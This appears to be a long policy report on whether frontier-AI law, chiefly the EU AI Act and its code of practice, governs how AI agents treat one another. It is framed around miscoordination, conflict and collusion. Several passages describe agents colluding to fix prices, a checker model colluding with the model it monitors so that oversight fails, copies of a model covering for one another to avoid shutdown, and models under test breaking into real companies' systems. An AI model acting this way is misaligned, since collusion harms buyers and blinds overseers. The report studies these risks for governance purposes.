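# Frontier AI rules and tests, and how AI agents must behave toward one another

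## What a conduct requirement for AI agents is

A conduct requirement is a binding rule on how an AI agent must treat the other agents it meets. Many agents run on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability available. Companies and private users have these agents write code, buy, sell and make bookings among other agents. Legislatures, government institutes and developers have written rules and tests for frontier models, but most of them deal with one model at a time, covering what it can do, how a person might misuse it and whether a thief could copy it.

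### Agents and the settings in which they meet

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and taking actions. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes how an agent works as a loop. A language model plans a step, and the software around it turns the plan into an action, such as a search or a file edit. The software then feeds the outcome back to the model, which plans the next step.

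A multi-agent setting is one in which two or more agents affect one another's results. The agents do not have to exchange messages. Reid and colleagues count any channel through which one agent's behaviour can come to depend on another's, including a folder that both read and write. The agents can also be the same product. A company can start many copies of one agent, each with its own task and memory, and the copies can interfere with one another.

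Who owns the agents matters more here than how many there are. An organisation that runs every agent in a system sets all their goals and permissions and can switch any of them off. When agents with different owners interact, nobody has that control. Some of these interactions happen on a platform whose rules bind every participant, and others happen on the open internet, where there is no common authority. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects such interactions to become routine, with agents negotiating prices and making bookings that no person looks at.

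It is still a little unclear how far along this is. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected agents to one another on purpose, though consumers' own agents had begun to turn up as "users" of company services. *¿Qué pasa cuando la IA empieza a hacer negocios con la IA?* (2026), Infobae's Spanish version of a Harvard Business Review article, covers sales between businesses, where agents may act for the firms on both sides. Of 55 executives in that field, only 45% thought their company was ready for a market in which agents generate or accept sales leads for it. The survey is small, but its result is consistent with agents meeting before anyone has arranged for it.

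Agents can fail as a group even when one organisation controls them all. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same institute, covers only such agents and identifies six ways this can happen. Its summary is that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". When the agents have several owners, nobody has the authority to fix the whole group, so an outside rule is most useful there.

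### The three parts of the definition

In *Regulation's Four Core Components* (The Regulatory Review, 2012), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese breaks every regulation down into a regulator, a target, a command and a consequence. The regulator differs between regimes, so this report uses the other three to define a conduct requirement as a binding rule that specifies who bears the duty, what behaviour toward other agents it requires, and what follows from a breach.

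An agent cannot pay a fine, so the duty has to fall on a person or an organisation. The EU AI Act defines two candidates. The provider develops a model or system and places it on the market, and the deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal activity. Choosing between them is hard with one agent and harder with several. *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems* (Srinivasan, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an agent from company X hands a task to an agent from company Y, which calls on a third from company Z, and harm results from the combination rather than from any single agent's work. No human chose that combination, and the deployer may not even know which agents took part. If a rule put the duty on "the developer", each of the three developers would be able to blame the others. *Q&A: Christian List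 on Swarms* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026) describes the problem more generally: laws apply to individuals or to organisations, and a swarm of agents is not obviously either.

The command can prescribe means or ends. For example, "An agent must identify itself before it negotiates" prescribes a means, while "an agent must not exhaust a resource that it shares with others" prescribes an end. The National Academies in the United States add a second distinction, between commands aimed at the components of a problem and those aimed at the problem as a whole. Rules for single models target components, and they fit badly where the harm comes from the group as a whole. Rules about means may also suppress the interactions they were meant to improve. In the simulated market that Infobae describes, a rigid protocol for how agents should interact hindered exchanges in their early and middle stages, while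 fuller disclosure of commercial information helped throughout.

The consequence attached to a requirement may be a fine, the loss of permission to sell, or a reward for compliance. Coglianese also distinguishes lump-sum penalties from those that grow with each unit of harm. The choice matters for AI agents because a flaw in one agent is repeated in every copy, and someone has to decide whether ten thousand identical acts count as one breach or ten thousand.

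Most duties in force for frontier models instead require a company to assess, document, report or secure something. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. A duty to assess would require the developer to find out beforehand whether its assistant does this. The test would have to measure propensity, what a model tends to do, rather than capability, since any competent assistant can make bookings. A duty to document would require the developer to record the finding, and a duty to report would require it to inform an authority, possibly after the restaurants have lost business. A duty to secure would require it to guard the model against theft and tampering. The developer could meet all four duties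 and still sell the assistant unchanged. A conduct requirement would make the bookings themselves a breach, for example through a rule that no agent may hold more reservations than its user means to keep.

The line is not perfectly sharp, because some commands, as Coglianese describes, leave both means and ends to the company and require it only to plan and write its own rules. Frontier developers publish two kinds of document that resemble such self-written rules. A safety framework sets out which risks the developer tests for and what it does when a threshold is reached. A model specification describes how the model is meant to behave. Even a detailed specification is not a conduct requirement if the developer can rewrite it at will and is accountable to nobody for departures from it.

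### A scale with four steps

Laws, codes, test programmes and company policies differ so much in form that a common measure is useful. The question for each is how far it goes on interaction between agents:

1. Interaction is ignored. The text covers the model as if it worked alone.
2. Interaction is named as a risk. Collusion, conflict or something similar appears in a list or a recital, with no specific duty attached.
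3. Interaction must be assessed. Somebody has to test or analyse what the model does among other agents, and perhaps to report the result, but no particular result counts as a violation.
4. Interaction is subject to a behavioural standard. The text lays down how an agent must act toward others, precisely enough for an observer to say whether a given act complied.

The second step is for texts that mention interaction between AI systems but do not regulate it. The EU code of practice, for example, names collusion between AI systems as a possible source of systemic risk, the AI Act's term for a large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The third step requires tests with more than one agent. A general duty to evaluate the model does not qualify because, as *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) points out, some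 failures between agents cannot be assessed by evaluating a model in isolation.

A text's legal force does not determine which step it reaches, so voluntary guidance can reach the fourth step while a statute stays on the first. A text contains a conduct requirement only if it reaches the fourth step, binds somebody and attaches a consequence.

Other researchers have measured which risks governance documents cover, on a much larger scale. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used a language model to sort more than 950 governance documents by the risks they cover. Multi-agent risks were among the three least covered topics. A later analysis by the MIT AI Risk Initiative also placed them near the bottom, but it drew on the same collection of documents, so it is hardly independent confirmation. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against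 Sector Vulnerability* (2026) measures both breadth and depth of coverage in 684 American federal documents, where depth means how substantively a document discusses a risk. These counts are good evidence that the subject is rare, but they cannot replace the four steps, because ten pages of concern about colluding agents would score as deep coverage and a one-line prohibition would not.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

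What might a behavioural standard be for? The usual classification of failures between agents comes from Hammond and colleagues, whose survey the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research charity, published in 2025. They ask two things of any group of agents: whether the agents want the same outcome, and whether people want them to cooperate. Three kinds of failure follow. (A fourth combination drops out. Where one agent's gain is always another's loss, there is nothing to cooperate about.)

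Miscoordination occurs when agents with compatible goals fail to act together successfully. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. When the two models shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without the special training failed in 2 of 40. The experimenters created the conflict deliberately, and the models are now old, so the failure rate can't be used to estimate how often such failures occur in practice. The experiment does show that two agents can block an ambulance even when each follows a good rule.

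Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any outcome, among agents whose interests partly differ, that is not on the Pareto frontier, meaning that some other outcome would have left at least one agent better off and none worse off. Wars and lawsuits are examples. Another would arise once everyone in town had the restaurant assistant, because every table would be reserved and few of the diners would come.

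Collusion is coordination between agents that benefits them or their principals (the people or firms they act for) at others' expense, or that goes against their developers' intentions. The standard example is the German petrol market, where many stations began using price-setting algorithms in 2017. According to the research that Hammond and colleagues cite, adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all non-monopoly markets. These margins are only indirect evidence of collusion, and there may never have been anything like an agreement. Collusion between machines is difficult to deal with partly because the law has traditionally focused on intent and communication, while a pricing algorithm may have no intent and may not need to exchange messages.

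The three failures call for different amounts of regulation. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as agents get better at communicating, whereas conflict and collusion arise from the agents' goals and may get worse as agents become more capable. A conduct requirement would therefore mainly need to address conflict and collusion, but agents need to cooperate more to avoid conflict and less to avoid collusion. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, sees the same tension in training, where developers want agents that gain from coordination but do not secretly collude.

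### Why "be cooperative" is not yet a standard

It is tempting to write the rule in two words. A pair of small calculations shows what goes wrong. The first is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a situation in which self-interest defeats both parties. Two agents, A and B, each choose to cooperate or to defect, and score as follows, with A's points first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
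|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A scores 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A scores 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A therefore does better by defecting either way, and the same holds for B. Two agents that consider only their own scores will both defect and score 1 each, although they would score 3 each if both cooperated. "Be cooperative" is good advice here, because a rule that made both cooperate would raise each score by 2 without harming anyone outside the game.

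Even here, it matters whom the rule binds. If only A must cooperate, A gets 0 and B gets 5. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) gives the example of a hundred fishing boats that are warned of whales. Ninety turn back and ten carry on and bring home the catch, which leaves it uncertain how many will turn back next time. A rule that forbade only conflict, as Hammond and colleagues define it, would let B exploit A. The outcome of 5 and 0 lies on the Pareto frontier, because no other outcome would make A better off without making B worse off.

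Now suppose that the two agents sell the same goods. When they compete on price, each earns 6. When both keep prices high, each earns 10. If an agent could earn more than 10 by undercutting the other, they face the same temptation as before, and keeping the price high is the cooperative move. Agents have made this move in experiments, such as those in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). High prices gain the agents 8 between them but lose the buyers 12. The total loss of 4 comes from purchases that no longer take place.

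Cooperation adds 4 points to the pair's total in the prisoner's dilemma and 8 in the market, so a test based only on the agents' own scores would wrongly rate the price-fixers as more cooperative. In a list of open problems that *Institutional AI* (2026) repeats, Idowu and colleagues call the task of separating harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation the boundary problem.

The obvious fix is to count the buyers too, which can be done in two ways. If the buyers in the example lost only 6, the total would rise by 2. A rule requiring the greatest overall gain would then allow the high prices, while a rule against harming outsiders would still forbid them. The second rule is stricter, and this report follows it. From here on, "cooperative conduct" means behaviour toward other agents that secures joint gains without harming people outside the arrangement.

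Taken literally, that is too strict, because it would count an ordinary supply contract between two agents as harm to the rival supplier who wanted the order. A workable rule needs a baseline, for instance what each outsider could have expected if the agents had competed normally. The overcharged buyers would then have a complaint, but the disappointed supplier would not. The rule would also have to account for an agent's job. Several AI safety methods have one model check another's work, and Hammond and colleagues observe that these methods fail as soon as the two collude. An agent assigned to check another has a duty to refuse to help it hide anything, however much both might gain.

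## The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since August 2024. It binds any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for models through its AI Office. The Act does not specify how AI agents must treat one another, but it does impose broad duties to assess and reduce risk. It is unclear whether those duties cover interactions between different companies' agents.

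Most of the Act is product-safety law for AI systems, meaning finished applications, and the duties it sets depend mainly on what people use a system for. Late in the negotiations, lawmakers added separate rules for the general-purpose models that these systems can be built on. An agent usually falls under both sets of rules because it is an application built on a general-purpose model.

### Which models the Act covers

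Article 3 of the AI Act (European Commission online edition) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform many distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities shown by the most advanced general-purpose models, so this threshold rises as those models improve.

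Under the Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the companies that build on one another's products.

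Article 51 determines which models carry the heavier duties. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. This threshold measures only the training of one model, not how many copies run afterwards or what they encounter.

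### What providers have to do

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation ready for the authorities, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Information about how agents interact fits best in what the provider tells those companies, which must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. A tendency to collude with other agents is arguably a limitation they should know about, but a provider can report it only if it has looked for it.

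Providers of models with systemic risk have four more duties under Article 55(1):

| Duty | What the provider must do | Where interaction could fit |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Test the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, including adversarial tests | A test with several agents would qualify, but the text does not ask for one |
| Risk assessment and mitigation | Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, "including their sources" | Interaction could be a source of such a risk |
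| Incidents | Track, document and report serious incidents | An incident could involve several agents |
| Cybersecurity | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately | Only where another agent is the attacker |

The evaluation duty can expand without an amendment because it refers to the state of the art. If tests with several agents became standard practice, a provider could hardly leave them out. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which has its own lists of risk sources. Under Article 55(2), providers that follow neither the code nor a European standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance.

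The preamble comes closer to addressing how AI agents behave toward one another. Its numbered paragraphs, called recitals, help courts interpret the articles but create no duties of their own. Recital 110 lists "the effects of interaction and tool use" among the risks, a phrase that could easily cover agents affecting one another. The examples that follow are control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure, so the drafters may have been thinking only of a model that operates machinery. The recital also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models, and events that start a chain reaction across a city or a whole field of activity. This barely puts the Act on the second step of the scale.

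The Act never defines "agent". In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) regard this as a deliberate choice to regulate AI systems whatever their architecture. The Commission takes a similar view in its guidance page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* It says that agents are not a separate category, but that the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model cover them, so both sets of rules apply. A model's autonomy and tool use can determine whether the Commission designates it as having systemic risk. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary", and a recent call for tenders includes work on testing agents' safety and security.

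This answers the question for a single agent. It is harder to answer for two agents from different companies, because each agent is a regulated product but the pair has no legal status.

The same guidance highlights the Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. These bans govern conduct, but they protect people, so an agent that deceives another agent breaks neither unless it also distorts a person's behaviour. In July 2026 the EU added a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. According to the preamble of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, the ban also covers systems not intended for this purpose if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The EU can therefore regulate a system's behaviour in some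 detail when the aim is to prevent a particular harm.

### Whether a risk between models belongs to each of them

A provider that wanted to leave other companies' agents out of its risk assessment could argue like this:

1. Article 55 obliges a provider to assess systemic risks and nothing else.
2. A systemic risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of a model.
3. A risk that appears only when several companies' models meet is specific to the meeting, and not to any model's capabilities.
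4. Therefore no provider has to assess it.

The text clearly covers only systemic risks, which excludes many cases. The restaurant assistant would not have a significant impact on the EU market, but agents that kept prices high across a whole industry might.

The provider's argument is weaker where it ties the risk to a single model. The definition refers to the capabilities of "models", and Article 55 to risks that may stem from the use of "models". The plural is weak evidence, because drafters often use it for any member of a class, but neither provision requires anyone to trace a risk to one model alone.

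The words "specific to" matter more. A strict reading limits the duty to risks that only the most advanced models create. That would exclude collusion, because simple pricing programs like those at the German petrol stations can apparently collude too. Recital 111 gives this reading some support, since it states that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities".

The strict reading excludes too much. Recital 110 lists discrimination and disinformation among the systemic risks, and far weaker models can produce both. Recital 111 itself accepts a model's reach as a separate ground for treating it as a systemic risk. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, also allows that risk may come through "reach, scalability, or scaffolding". Scaffolding is the software around a model that turns it into an agent, so the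 Commission was evidently considering more than the model alone.

On a more moderate reading, which fits both the definition and the recitals, a risk is specific to high capabilities to the extent that those capabilities create it or make it worse. The definition would then exclude simple price-matching but cover collusion that takes real skill, such as agents agreeing on a plan in messages that a human reader would think harmless.

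A risk that arises when models interact can be attributed to each of them. Suppose two trading agents from different companies set off a wave of sales that neither would have started alone. Each agent is a necessary cause of that wave. The test in Article 55 is only whether a risk "may stem from" the use of a model, and running a model alongside other companies' models is an ordinary use.

The reference to sources is the best textual argument for including interaction. Interaction need not itself be a systemic risk. It can be the source of a risk that the recital already lists, such as the disruption of a critical sector. If a provider assessed that disruption but ignored a likely route to it, the assessment would be incomplete. However, "their" in "their sources" refers to systemic risks, so the resulting harm must still meet the definition.

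The provider's lack of control over the other model is a better defence than an argument about grammar. The provider cannot inspect a competitor's model, may not know which models its own will meet, and cannot rule out a new version next week. A company facing a heavy fine can fairly insist on knowing in advance what would count as compliance. It could add that the Act already provides for combinations through the "downstream provider", a company that integrates a model into a system, and that a company that deliberately joins two models should answer for the result.

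That last point holds for products that somebody assembles, but when agents meet on the open internet, no one has assembled them into a product. As for control, a provider can test its model against copies of itself and against competitors' public versions. It would have to answer for its own model's propensities, which it can change.

On balance, the text supports including interaction, at least for large-scale harm to which advanced capabilities contribute. The case is easiest to make when all the agents are copies of one model, because the provider then controls every side of the interaction. But the question is unsettled. In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) asked the AI Office for guidance on risk that emerges only between agents, and considered it unclear "whether model providers bear any responsibility for it at all".

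If providers do bear it, the Act reaches the third step of the scale for their models. The duty to mitigate goes somewhat further, because a provider that found its agents rigging prices across Europe and released them unchanged would be in breach. Yet the Act does not describe acceptable behaviour, so it does not reach the fourth step.

### The rules for high-risk systems

The Act's clearest words about AI systems affecting one another are in the part that deals with applications. Its definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems". Article 9, one of the rules for high-risk systems in Chapter III, requires a risk-management process throughout the system's life, in which the provider must estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge under such misuse. Together,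 these provisions require the provider to assess interaction, at least where another system could lead to its own being used outside its intended purpose.

Article 15(4) adds that high-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, "in particular due to their interaction with natural persons or other systems". This protects a system from problems arising from its surroundings, so a pricing agent that colluded without error would satisfy the requirement.

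Articles 9 and 15 apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its purpose falls within one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Many agents meet neither condition. Nannini and colleagues classify an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk, while one that qualifies sales leads and sends offers mainly has to meet transparency and data-protection rules. The agents most likely to collude over prices would therefore usually fall outside both articles.

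These articles also do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the July 2026 regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed areas and from 2 August 2028 to those tied to regulated products. If a provider lawfully puts even one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, later units of the same design can go on sale without meeting the new requirements.

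The Omnibus also gives the AI Office sole charge, with some exceptions, of supervising AI systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying model. National authorities generally supervise the rest. If a model developer's own agent had a damaging encounter with a start-up's agent built on a rival's model, the AI Office would investigate the developer's agent and a national authority would investigate the start-up's.

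### Powers and fines

The rules for general-purpose AI models, by contrast, have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it demand documents and any other information it needs to judge compliance.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, or have independent experts do so, when the information it has gathered is insufficient or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces, and for the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can also have the provider switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the tests.

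Article 92 covers access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", in the singular. It does not forbid the AI Office from obtaining several companies' models and running them together, but each request must state its own legal basis, purpose and reasons. An investigation of how five models behave as a group would need five justified requests, and the evidence to justify them might not exist until the models had been run together.

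Article 93 covers what the Commission can require afterwards. It may request measures to comply with Article 53 and with Article 54, which concerns providers' representatives in the EU. It may request mitigation if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at Union level. It may also have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The provision on compliance measures does not mention Article 55, so a request to mitigate a risk between agents would have to follow an evaluation. During talks with the AI Office, a provider can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, which the Commission can make binding. These could in principle include commitments about how a model will behave toward other agents.

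The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of a provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies above a turnover of €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the relevant rules, withholds information or access, or fails to carry out a requested measure. It must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, as well as any commitments under a code of practice. Article 101 doesn't set a fine for each harmful act, so ten thousand identical acts by copies of one agent would affect the fine mainly by making the overall infringement more serious.

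The Commission's first formal information requests focused on how providers guard their models against security threats, allow outside testing and monitor models after release, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

### Whether the design suits agents

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the difficulty lies in the Act's design, which assumes that the boundaries of a model or system can be drawn when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that every company involved has a clearly defined role. Agents strain these assumptions because they adapt as they work, and because responsibility for them is spread over model developers, system builders and deployers who often know little about one another's part.

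The Act's assumptions also fit poorly with groups of agents that have different owners. Its main duties fall on whoever puts something on the market or into service, and nobody does either with a group of agents that meet by chance. If one company assembled the same agents into a product, that product would be an AI system and the company would be its provider, although the danger could be the same in both cases.

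Gardhouse and colleagues, however, mostly consider agents one at a time. They examine performance, misuse, privacy, equity and oversight, and their opening example is a single Anthropic agent that ran an office vending machine at a loss. They do not study interaction between agents, although their criticism applies to it by extension.

Nannini and colleagues are less critical of the Act. They think it already addresses the risks of agents in principle, and that providers mainly lack instructions. They advise providers to begin with a full inventory of an agent's external actions, including the systems it connects to and the people it affects. But they conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

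The Act's vagueness has some merit, because a general duty to assess systemic risk can cover dangers its drafters did not foresee. A law that named particular kinds of agent in 2024 would probably be outdated already. But the vagueness also means that providers have to guess what the duty includes, and the AI Office would have to defend its interpretation in court before a fine could stand.

The Commission has told its critics that it has the powers it needs. In September 2026, after several developers had reported that models under test had got into real companies' systems, a spokesperson told reporters that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the legal powers exist but that the AI Office needs more resources, expertise and political backing. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije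 Universiteit Brussel was more doubtful, because the Act is product legislation and its application to models still in testing is disputed.

The spokesperson was responding to a proposal to slow AI development, and the remark does not resolve the question of interaction between agents. The Commission can take a dangerous model off the market, but Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares that a provider can respond that it has shut the model down and moved to another. Pandit would prefer regulators to specify which safeguards they could demand, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer has dealt with the problem.

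## The EU code of practice and its mentions of collusion and conflict

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, sets out named steps for meeting the broad duties of Article 55. It lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict between AI systems among the possible sources of systemic risk, and a provider that follows the code must consult that list. But the code does not specify how a model should treat other agents, and some providers could probably complete the steps without testing two agents together.

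### Legal status and signatories

Independent experts wrote the code in three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act.

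Samwald, Bengio and colleagues state in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* that adherence to the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The AI Office could therefore find that a signatory had followed every measure and still neglected a systemic risk. A provider cannot ignore a kind of interaction just because the code does not mention it.

In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories to the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Another company, xAI, had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, according to *AI Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm UGGC Avocats. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list either.

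The number of companies that apply the safety chapter is probably much smaller. When its chairs drafted it, they assumed the systemic-risk rules would cover only about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A company that neither has nor plans a systemic-risk model may choose whether to sign this chapter, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

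In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler infers from those requests, sent in August 2026, that the office expects companies either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If that is right, the code is becoming a standard for non-signatories too. Mätzler's firm represents model providers, so the inference draws on some practical experience, but the Act requires non-signatories to comply with the law, not the code.

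### Where the code mentions interaction

Most of the relevant wording is in Appendix 1.3, which lists possible sources of systemic risk. The appendix sorts them into capabilities, propensities, and a third group, "affordances" and other sources, which includes what a model's configuration and surroundings allow it to do. Measure 5.1, on safety mitigations, contains one more mention.

| Place in the code | Content | Category |
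|---|---|---|
| Appendix 1.3.2, point 7 | Lawlessness: acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties that a person in a similar position would have, or to the legally protected interests of the people affected | Propensity |
| Appendix 1.3.2, point 9 | "Colluding" with other AI models or systems | Propensity |
| Appendix 1.3.2, point 10 | Mis-coordination or conflict with other AI models or systems | Propensity |
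| Appendix 1.3.3, point 1 | Access to tools, including other AI models or systems | Affordance or other source |
| Appendix 1.3.3, point 12 | Interactions with other AI models or systems | Affordance or other source |
| Measure 5.1, example 7 | Techniques for safe "ecosystems of AI agents", such as model identification, specialised communication protocols and incident monitoring tools | Example of a mitigation |

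Points 9 and 10 list the same three failures as the survey by Hammond and colleagues, published earlier in 2025. The code's glossary defines deception but none of these three, so it doesn't help a provider with the boundary problem. For example, two agents might share information to fill a lorry efficiently or to keep freight prices high. Both are coordination, and the code has no test for telling them apart.

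The glossary defines "model" on its own in the chapter as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, while "AI model" also covers every other model. A frontier model that colludes with a simple pricing program therefore falls within point 9.

Miscoordination does not fit well in a list of one model's tendencies. In the driving experiment by Hammond and colleagues, a provider could have examined either model alone and found nothing wrong. Point 12 covers such cases because it treats the interaction itself as a possible source of risk.

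Lawlessness comes closest to a standard of behaviour, because it compares what the model does with what the law would require of a person. If two sales managers would break competition law by agreeing on a price, a sales agent that made the same agreement would be acting lawlessly. An observer could apply that test to a particular act, but the code uses it only to describe a possible source of risk and does not forbid the act. The test would also add little where the law allows people to do the same thing.

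Appendix 1.4 then names four "specified systemic risks" that every provider under the chapter has to address:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale cyber offence
- harmful manipulation of people

None of these four risks is a multi-agent risk, although interaction between agents could lead to any of them. For example, several agents might help one another avoid being shut down. The appendix's examples of what may lead to loss of control include deception, self-replication and power-seeking, but not collusion. Other risks, such as industry-wide price-fixing, must qualify as systemic before any of the later steps apply.

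### A tendency to collude, step by step

Suppose a provider's model runs buying and selling agents for thousands of firms, and these agents tend to settle on high prices when they interact. Under the code, the provider would identify and analyze the risk, decide whether it is acceptable, mitigate it if it is not, and report to the AI Office.

Under Measure 2.1, the provider must compile a list of risks that could be systemic. Samwald and colleagues give examples that the provider must draw on, including economic security, which would cover price-fixing. The provider must then analyse the characteristics of each risk, such as its sources, using Appendix 1.3, so it has to consider collusion at least briefly.

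The duty first weakens here, because the appendix lists its entries only as "potential" sources. The harm to buyers must also meet the Act's definition of systemic risk. If the provider reasonably concludes that the harm does not, the provider may stop there, and its only remaining duty on price-fixing is to describe in its report how it identified risks. The provider could not stop merely because other companies' agents contributed, because the glossary defines a source as a factor that might give rise to systemic risk "alone or in combination with other factors". That definition answers part of the argument about shared causes under Article 55.

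If the risk qualifies, Measure 2.2 requires the provider to write "appropriate" scenarios of how it might come about. The provider decides how many to write and in what detail, and none of them has to include a second agent. For loss of control, it could describe a single model that escapes its restrictions and leave out a group of copies that cover for one another. Because the later risk modelling must build on these scenarios, an omission could easily carry through to the end of the assessment.

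Measure 3.2 requires model evaluations that are at least state of the art. They must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and emergent properties, so a provider cannot run only a fixed set of questions. But the measure asks for tests of "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", and the "and/or" arguably lets a provider measure how skilfully its model could collude without measuring how often it does. Simulations are the obvious way to study a market of agents, but they are one of several methods that the provider may choose.

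Appendix 3.2 is stricter and gives the code's firmest basis for a duty to test interaction. It requires testing to at least match the model's expected use, for instance by giving the model equivalent tools and scaffolding. The provider must consider the AI systems it plans to build the model into, and also known uses of similar models unless it can rule out the same uses for its own. If its product runs ten copies of the model as a team, testing one copy alone does not match the expected use.

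The code gives a weaker basis for testing agents that meet by chance, because its appendix refers to a model's integration into systems, and two strangers' agents on the open internet are not one system. But the selling agent is itself a system that contains the model, and its ordinary work is dealing with other agents. A test without any trading partners would hardly reproduce that work.

The provider does not need independent external evaluators for a given risk if the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the earlier one on lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The provider must also foresee no materially different risk scenario and know of no difference, including in propensities, that would materially increase the risk. A provider that has never looked for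 collusion will not know of any such difference in collusion, which makes the exemption easier to obtain.

The next weak point is Measure 4.1, under which the provider decides whether a risk is acceptable. It normally uses risk tiers, which it must define in terms of capabilities and "may additionally" define in terms of propensities. Two models could have equal scores for negotiating skill while one fixes prices in 2 of 100 simulated markets and the other in 60. Tiers based only on skill would put both models at the same level.

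However, the provider can't simply discard that difference. Measure 3.4 requires it to estimate the probability and severity of harm, and it must consider the results of the analysis when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. For risks other than the four specified ones, it may also replace tiers with other criteria if tiers are unsuitable, so it could set a maximum rate of collusion for price-fixing. Loss of control is one of the four, so the provider must have capability tiers for it even if it adds other criteria.

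The provider may proceed with the model only if it finds all the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must first make them acceptable by adding mitigations and, where necessary, restricting or withdrawing the model, and then repeat the assessment. This limits what the provider may release, but the provider writes the criteria and has to justify them to the AI Office.

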